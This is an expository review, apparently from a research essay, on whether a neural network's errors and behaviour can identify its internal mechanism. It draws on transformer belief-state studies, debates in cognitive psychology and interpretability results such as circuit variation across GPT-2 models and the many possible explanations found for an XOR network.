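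Transformers do not always learn what they can represent. In Hu's experiments, a fixed depth was enough for processes in which the influence of the past fades quickly. More structured processes needed a depth that grew roughly with the logarithm of the sequence length. On some processes, transformers of every depth tested did poorly even on short sequences, while recurrent networks succeeded.

Depth can also let one layer's result determine what the next layer measures. Raj and Reddy (2026), in *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, compared networks that inferred the hidden weights in a regression by pooling the same number of values from the examples, either one per layer or all in a single layer. Under a Gaussian prior, a measurement reduces uncertainty by the same amount whatever its result, so using that result to choose the next measurement has no benefit. Deep and shallow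 networks had about the same error, as predicted.

The other prior was a tree with eight levels of branching and 256 possible sets of weights. Knowing the first branch makes half of the remaining measurements irrelevant, so a deeper network should do better. The single-layer network matched the best non-adaptive strategy that Raj and Reddy could find. The deep network had a lower error than that strategy but a higher error than a simple procedure that follows the tree one branch at a time, which is evidence for an adaptive but imperfect search.

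Raj and Reddy tested this by running the deep network on one set of weights while replacing its attention keys with those it had computed for another set. The error rose sharply when the two sets were on branches that separated early and the substitution began in an early layer, but it hardly changed when the branches were close together. This result holds even if their search missed the best non-adaptive strategy.

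Kang, Lee and Cheng (2026) construct a transformer that uses gradient descent to approximate the Bayesian prediction in Gaussian process regression, and bound its error in terms of the number of attention layers (*Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context*). Extra layers add steps of the same calculation rather than a choice of what to measure next.

Even long training may not remove the remaining error. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 four-layer transformers on Mess3 for 10 million steps, ten times as long as Shai and colleagues trained theirs. The activations came steadily closer to the exact beliefs. But in one network trained for 100 million steps, the error in the encoded beliefs eventually rose again and began to level off.

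Farrugia-Roberts suggests that the network was converging on a nearby approximation that it could represent, and passed close to the exact beliefs on the way. Farrugia-Roberts proposed this explanation after the error had started to rise but before it levelled off, and correctly predicted the levelling off. A simple version of the explanation didn't fit the error curve, and the evidence comes from a single network.

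### From small networks to language models

The details of the constrained update don't directly apply to large language models. Piotrowski and colleagues note that attention no longer matches the formula when the first layer has many heads. A language model must also infer the process from the prompt, whereas the small networks learned it during training.

Balcells and colleagues tested whether language models represent belief states. They gave six open-weight models, including Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models. By the end of the sequences, weighted sums of the activations recovered the exact beliefs with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99 at the best layer. Most of the processes were new. In three of the four families of processes, next-letter probabilities don't fully determine the beliefs. In two of those families, the activations contained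 more information about the beliefs than those probabilities could explain. In the third, the result depended on the settings of the process.

They then altered the activations at the last ten positions to encode a different belief. The models' predictions moved towards those the new belief implied, while inserting random beliefs had no such effect. The intervention could still have worked through the part of the belief that determines the next letter. The experiments also used processes that language models predict well, so the results may not hold for other processes.

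Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) interpret similar evidence differently in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*. They conclude that language models approximate the answer from a limited window of recent letters rather than by recursively updating a belief. In a one-layer transformer trained on a single process, they found that the weights almost exactly matched those of a linear predictor that uses the last eight letters.

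That result is compatible with the constrained update, which is also a weighted sum over past letters. The linear predictor can have any weight for each letter at each distance, while the constrained update's weights are derived from partial Bayesian inference.

The two groups' results for large models are also closer than their conclusions suggest. On Balcells's four main examples, Qwen3.5-9B predicted about as well as an ideal predictor that uses only the last 4 to 11 letters. A network could compute a good approximate belief from a window of that size.

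Dai and colleagues found that altering Qwen-3-1.7B's activity to match their window-based predictor changed the output more reliably than altering it to match the alternatives they tested. But for that predictor, they inserted its scores for the next letter, which are already close to the model's output, so a strong effect is less surprising. They also found that OLMo-2-1B's activations encoded the exact beliefs well, yet replacing all of its activity at the chosen layer and position did not shift the prediction. So recovering a belief from a network's activations is not enough to show that the network uses it there.

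Ordinary text is harder still to study, because its hidden states are unknown. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) trained a model on text written by another model that researchers had steered through eight hidden states. The trained model's activations contained a noisier version of the ideal observer's beliefs. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) planted no hidden states and searched a pretrained language model for triangles and similar shapes that might encode beliefs. Only one candidate passed both a prediction test and an intervention test.

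## Whether errors alone can identify a mechanism

Two mechanisms that agree on every possible input make the same errors, so no test of behaviour can tell them apart. In the coin-flip experiments, for example, a leaky counter whose total has settled makes the same predictions as online gradient descent after any sequence of flips. Other mechanisms agree only on the inputs that researchers have tried, and testing them on different inputs can distinguish them. The leaky counter and the Bayesian who expects the coin to change make nearly the same prediction after HHHHTTTT, but their predictions differ more after HHHH.

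When errors fail to distinguish two mechanisms, the test may have been too weak, or the mechanisms may produce the same errors in every possible test. The result looks the same either way, so it is easy to mistake a weak test for a permanent limit. Psychologists have made both this mistake and the reverse.

### Images and propositions

In the 1970s, psychologists disagreed about whether people store what they see as something like pictures or as abstract statements, called propositions. In *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, Anderson (1978) argued that behaviour could not decide the question. A theory of representation predicts nothing until someone adds the processes that encode a stimulus, transform the result and turn it into a response. A theorist can therefore offset a change in the representation by changing the processes.

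In Anderson's example, people see a tilted letter and decide whether it is normal or a mirror image. They take longer when the letter is further from upright. On the picture theory, the mind holds the letter as a grid of filled and empty cells, and rotates the grid in small steps until the letter is upright. On the propositional theory, the mind holds a list of statements about the letter's lines, including the angle of each key point, and adjusts these angles in small steps. If each step is 5 degrees, the mind takes 18 steps to turn a letter lying on its side upright under either theory, so both predict the same delay.

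The general proof uses a translation f, which turns each representation in the original theory into one in the rival theory without losing any distinctions, so that f can also run backwards. If the original theory transforms representations by T, the rival can use

T′ = f ∘ T ∘ f⁻¹

To do this, the rival translates back, applies T and translates forward again. It therefore passes through a matching state at every step and gives the same responses. It also takes the same time if it can do the extra translation quickly enough. Anderson accepted that knowledge of the brain might rule out such a speed-up, but thought nobody had that knowledge.

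Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem doesn't support Anderson's conclusion, because different representations can lead to qualitatively different performance. The rival theory that the theorem guarantees turns its statements back into a picture, rotates the picture and describes the result, so a believer in mental pictures could fairly call it a picture theory. Anderson's answer was that simpler rivals usually exist in practice, as they do for the tilted letters. But the theorem doesn't guarantee them, and a simple rival may well make different predictions. For example, the propositional theory predicts that a complicated shape takes longer to rotate because it has more angles to adjust, unless the mind adjusts them all at once.

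Anderson still thought experiments could help researchers choose between theories. Many theories make different predictions, and an experiment that refutes one theory also refutes all its equivalents. Anderson thought that no existing theory of either kind accounted for all the results on imagery, so there was plenty left to test. Researchers might even be able to identify the representation from behaviour if they could justify limits on which theories to consider.

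Response times can provide some of the missing evidence. According to *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, only indirect evidence about intermediate states can favour one of several programs with the same outputs, and the philosopher and psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn thought most of this evidence concerns relative complexity, meaning how much harder some inputs are than others. A transformer passes every token through the same number of layers, so a single prediction offers little evidence of this kind. Reasoning models offer more, because the number of reasoning tokens can show which inputs are harder, as it did for o1-preview on acronyms.

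### Serial and parallel search

Anderson also cited the question of whether people search through several items one at a time (serially) or all at once (in parallel). Behavioural data seemed unable to settle this question too, but it proved more tractable. In 1966, the psychologist Saul Sternberg had asked people whether an item belonged to a short list they had just memorised. Response times rose linearly with the length of the list, which many psychologists took as proof of serial search.

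Townsend (1990), in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, explains that Sternberg's result ruled out parallel search with unlimited capacity, in which each item takes as long as it would alone, but not parallel search with limited capacity, in which the items compete for resources. In the calculations below, a single item takes 40 milliseconds on average, and the times follow an exponential distribution. With fixed capacity, the items share a constant total processing rate, and when one finishes, the remaining items divide its share.

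| Task | Number of items | Serial | Parallel, unlimited capacity | Parallel, fixed capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check every item | 1, 2, 4 | 40, 80, 160 ms | 40, 60, 83 ms | 40, 80, 160 ms |
| Every item is a target, stop at the first | 1, 2, 4 | 40, 40, 40 ms | 40, 20, 10 ms | 40, 40, 40 ms |

When people have to check every item, the serial and fixed-capacity searches take equally long. If every item is a target and people can stop as soon as they find one, extra targets don't make a serial search faster, but they do speed up unlimited-capacity search and many kinds of limited-capacity search. Most experiments of this type have favoured parallel search. But extra targets don't speed up the fixed-capacity search in the table either, so constant times would not have shown whether the search was serial or parallel.

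Errors can help distinguish mechanisms when average response times do not. Suppose a display of five letters disappears before anyone could finish reading it. A serial reader has at most one letter partly processed at that moment, whereas a parallel reader may have several, so parallel reading predicts more trials in which people mistake several letters for similar-looking ones. This test could separate serial from fixed-capacity parallel search, as long as people build up each letter from its features. It couldn't separate parallel search from a system that switches rapidly between letters, which is one reason Townsend recommends combining several methods.

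In *Experimental Discrimination of the World's Simplest and Most Antipodal Models*, Townsend, Yang and Burns (2011) write that serial and parallel models are "shockingly hard to tell apart" and that researchers have often confused this distinction with others, such as capacity and the rule for when to stop. The same caution applies to the models described earlier that take images as well as text. Their lower accuracy with more objects shows only that their capacity is limited, so their mix-ups of colour and shape are better evidence of parallel processing.

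### Noise and sampling

Two current theories of human probability judgment offer different explanations for the same biases, including conservatism, the tendency to give estimates too close to 0.5.

Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, attribute conservatism to noise. They suppose that people judge how likely an event is by counting how many remembered episodes include it, but misread each episode with a small probability d. If the true proportion is P, the average estimate is

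P(1 − d) + (1 − P)d = P + d − 2dP

With d = 0.1, the average estimate is 0.82 for an event with a probability of 0.9 and 0.18 for one with a probability of 0.1. Misreadings are equally likely in both directions, but a common event is usually present, so there are more chances to miss it than to record it when it is absent.

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, suppose instead that people count correctly but use only a small sample of remembered or imagined cases. Small samples often give extreme proportions, so people adjust for this with a general-purpose prior. If k of N cases include the event, the estimate is (k + β)/(N + 2β), which is the coin-flip formula with a Beta(β,β) prior. Its average is

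(NP + β) / (N + 2β)

With eight cases and β = 1, an event with a probability of 0.9 again gets 0.82. The agreement is exact for every P, because the two formulas are the same when d = β/(N + 2β). Conservatism is a by-product of bad reading on the noise account, but it improves accuracy on the sampling account. If all probabilities from 0 to 1 are equally common, the adjustment lowers the mean squared error of an eight-case estimate from 0.021 to 0.017.

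Costello and Watts's best evidence against heuristics doesn't distinguish noise from sampling either. They asked people for the probabilities of two events, of both happening and of at least one happening. Probability theory requires that

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

Suppose the true values are 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.8. With d = 0.1, the average estimates are 0.58, 0.50, 0.34 and 0.74. Three of the four are biased, but the biases cancel, so the first two minus the last two is still zero. The biases in people's answers also came very close to cancelling. Separate heuristics would produce this only by coincidence, but it is predicted by any theory in which all four estimates are pulled towards 0.5 by the same proportion, including the sampling theory.

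The variation between repeated estimates is more useful for telling the two theories apart. *Investigating the symmetry of human probability judgment biases* notes that they predict the same averages but different relations between average and variance. The table compares the sampling account with a version of the noise account in which people also recall only eight episodes.

| True probability | Average estimate, both accounts | Standard deviation, noise | Standard deviation, sampling |
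|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

The two theories are easiest to tell apart using an event that never happens. Someone who counts correctly finds no cases and always answers 0.10, while someone who misreads episodes gives varying answers. But the comparison depends on details that neither theory specifies. For example, in Costello and Watts's original version, people check every episode in memory, and the standard deviation of their answers is the same for all events.

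Tee, Sundh and colleagues (2024) found in five dice experiments that people's estimates were biased towards low values and varied most below 0.5. The sampling account can reproduce this with a prior that favours low probabilities. The noise account could match the average estimates if one kind of misreading were more common than the other. But if people recall a fixed number of episodes, the variance would still be highest when the average estimate is 0.5. The result therefore favours sampling, although the asymmetric prior was added to the original theory, and the theory explains less if researchers can change the prior to fit each result.

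### The distance to the nearest rival

*Same behavior, different mechanism*, by He, Wu and colleagues (2026), gives a general way to calculate whether an experiment can settle a claim about a mechanism. The calculation starts with the true mechanism, θ, and all the mechanisms θ′ that would make the claim false. The information distance between θ and the nearest of these is

D = max over w of [ min over θ′ of Σ wₐ × KL(θ, θ′ on trial type a) ]

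The KL divergence is the average evidence, in nats, that one trial of type a gives for θ over θ′ when θ is true. The weights wₐ are the proportions of trials of each type. The minimum corresponds to the rival that is hardest to exclude, and the maximum to the mix of trials that excludes it fastest. (Strictly, the minimum is a limit that the rivals may approach without reaching.) To establish the claim with at most a 5% risk of asserting it falsely, researchers need at least log(20)/D trials on average, or about 3/D.

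The coin-flip models show how much the choice of trial matters. Suppose a network is a leaky counter with a discount factor of 0.8, the only rival is the Bayesian who expects a new coin one time in five, and researchers see only the network's sampled guesses. A guess after HHHH is worth 0.072 nats, so they need at least 41 or so. A guess after HHHHTTTT is worth about 0.0005 nats, so they need more than 5,000. (Researchers who can read the probabilities directly could separate these two exact models with one reading. Their difficulty is that each model comes in many versions.)

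If a rival gives the same distribution of outputs on every type of trial the experiment allows, every KL term for that rival is zero, and so is D. More trials then don't help, because at any sample size, a rule that asserts the claim 5% of the time when it is false will also assert it at most 5% of the time when it is true.

He and colleagues construct two tiny networks that respond identically at a certain delay between input and output. In one, four noisy units feed back into each other, while the other is a chain in which signals travel only forward. The networks differ in integrated information, which one theory of consciousness uses to measure how far a system works as a unified whole. It is 0.28 bits in the recurrent network and zero in the chain. Someone who only sets the input and reads the output at that delay can never tell the networks apart, but recording one internal unit distinguishes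 them at odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

He and colleagues prove that, for any chosen delay, every recurrent network has a feed-forward network that behaves identically. Measuring at another delay can expose the difference, so the result doesn't show that behaviour never reveals the mechanism. Recordings of a network's units can also be ambiguous. When they left one of four units unrecorded, networks gave identical recordings even though their integrated information differed by up to 1.13 bits, close to the maximum of 1.21 bits for a network of that size.

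### Equal accuracy with different circuits

He and colleagues also looked at networks that had learned their mechanisms through training. They trained 30 small recurrent networks to report whether the number of 1s so far in a six-digit binary sequence was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy.

Activation patching between runs with different beginnings was used to find which of a network's six hidden units carried the running answer. If the network then continued as though it had received the other beginning, the patched units were enough to carry the answer. The smallest set that worked more than 90% of the time had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

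They found similar differences in language models. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is the name that appears once. The original GPT-2 small needed three attention heads to carry the answer. Five models with the same architecture, which differed from each other only in their random starting weights, needed two. All six were between 98.9% and 99.8% accurate. At a threshold of 95% instead of 90%, some of the five needed two heads and others three.

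The threshold makes some of these differences look larger than they are. With a 90% threshold, if the best pair of heads works 89.9% of the time in one model and 90.1% in another, the first model needs at least three heads and the second needs two, though the models are nearly the same. In one language model, the number of heads needed at the 95% threshold went from two to three and back during the second half of training. The GPT-2 difference is more convincing because it held across all five other models.

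These results show that accuracy does not determine the circuit, but they don't rule out that the pattern of errors could. The recurrent networks made no errors on the 64 possible sequences, so there was no pattern to study. Longer sequences might have produced one, as they did for Agarwal and colleagues' two transformers. The GPT-2 models did make errors, but two models can both be 99% accurate and still fail on different sentences.

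Claims about circuits also need enough data. Researchers commonly test candidate sets of heads on a batch of prompts and report any set that passes the threshold. Sets that actually missed the threshold by half a percentage point still passed 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000.

### Several explanations inside one network

Looking inside a network can also leave too many possible explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Several sequences of simpler operations compute XOR, including "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". The researchers wanted to know which of these algorithms the network used and where.

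They first listed every sub-network that could compute XOR perfectly by itself, and found 85. They then looked for ways to interpret the units in each sub-network as logical operations, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per sub-network, or about 45,500 in all.

Their other method started from two candidate algorithms and searched for units that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps. In a perfect match, changing the units affected the output exactly as changing the corresponding step would. The method found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. When they enlarged the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second.

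The large counts of incompatible explanations exaggerate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they only place the same algorithm in different units, and adding an idle connection to a working sub-network can produce another working sub-network. More importantly, two different algorithms passed a strict causal test in the same network.

XOR also has only four possible inputs, so an explanation has little behaviour to match. When the researchers increased the number of logical operations a network was trained on from one to four, the number of explanations fell, perhaps because each operation could use less of the network. Richer behaviour may therefore narrow the possibilities inside a network as well. But scale alone doesn't seem to narrow them. The last few layers of a larger network, trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, contained 3,209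 working sub-networks.

These results are consistent with He and colleagues' finding that exactly one pair of heads was sufficient in each of the five GPT-2 models. That finding shows which heads carry the answer, but not what algorithm they use.

Méloux and colleagues point out that several explanations may be acceptable if each lets people predict and control the network. This is reasonable when the goal is to change the network's answer, but less satisfactory when the explanations disagree about new inputs, since only one of them can be right.

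*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a more basic danger. The title refers to a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "responses" because they had not corrected for the number of comparisons. The paper reports a similar result for BERT, a language model, when its weights were random. A simple classifier trained on the model's activity detected the sentiment of film reviews better than chance, although the model had learned nothing about sentiment. Random weights still preserve some information about which words are in the text.

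The paper gives two reasons why several explanations can fit. The first is underspecification, where the data are too limited to distinguish between them, and the paper recommends considering a narrower class of explanations. The second is overdetermination, where the network contains several pathways that can each produce the behaviour alone. More specific interventions are the better remedy in that case.

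It also recommends comparing each finding with what the same method finds in a randomised network, much as Deutch and colleagues used untrained models to check the gradient-descent account. Error signatures need the same control when they are used to infer what a network has learned. Chowdhury's untrained network already had a U-shaped influence curve, so a U shape alone isn't evidence of learning.

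### What behavioural evidence can still do

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, defend behavioural evidence by arguing that it is not sharply separate from the study of mechanisms. In their view, behaviour shows what needs explaining and limits the plausible explanations. They recommend looking beyond overall success to unusual cases, patterns of failure and other behaviour characteristic of particular algorithms.

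Errors are most clearly useful for excluding whole families of mechanisms, including members that nobody has thought of. Order effects, for example, exclude full-batch gradient descent. However, an error refutes a mechanism only in combination with other assumptions, as Anderson said of representations and processes. Full-batch descent could still produce order effects if positional information disturbed it, but that version is worth keeping only if it makes a further prediction, such as that removing the positional information will remove the order effects.

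A network's behaviour also constrains explanations of its internals. Gao and Gao's circuit, for example, would be incomplete if it explained the correct answers but not the failures that led them to the gate. This constraint is weak when a network makes no mistakes. All 45,500 or so explanations of the XOR network reproduce its correct answers. Requiring them to match its exact numerical outputs would probably rule out many, because removing parts of a network usually changes those numbers even when the final answer stays the same.

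Testing new conditions is a very effective way to distinguish mechanisms that agree only on the inputs tried so far. Changing HHHHTTTT to HHHH made the coin-flip models more than 100 times easier to separate. But the experimenter has to work out where the mechanisms disagree, and adding trials of the same kind helps much less. If the mechanisms agree everywhere, choosing between them requires internal evidence or a judgment about simplicity.

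Graded predictions help distinguish theories when a rival theory's parameters can't be tuned to give the same predictions. Measuring conservatism more precisely wouldn't separate noise from sampling, because the misreading rate in the noise theory can be set to produce the same conservatism as the prior and sample size in the sampling theory. The variance of the estimates does separate them, because the parameters that fit the average estimates also constrain the variance. An experimenter can therefore fit each model to the average estimates and then test it on their variance.

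Errors can identify a mechanism most easily when the list of candidates is short. Ten independent yes-or-no signatures could in principle distinguish 1,024 mechanisms. But if the true mechanism isn't on the list, the tests may still rule out all but one candidate, and that one will be wrong. The list therefore needs a justification independent of the errors.

Anderson saw no good way to justify such a list for the human mind. Researchers who study neural networks are in a better position, because they know the architecture and often the training data. Piotrowski and colleagues, for example, used the fact that attention weights cannot be negative to predict where a network with one attention head would fail. Knowing the architecture narrows the list much less for a large language model, whose many heads and layers could implement almost any mechanism researchers have proposed for short prompts.
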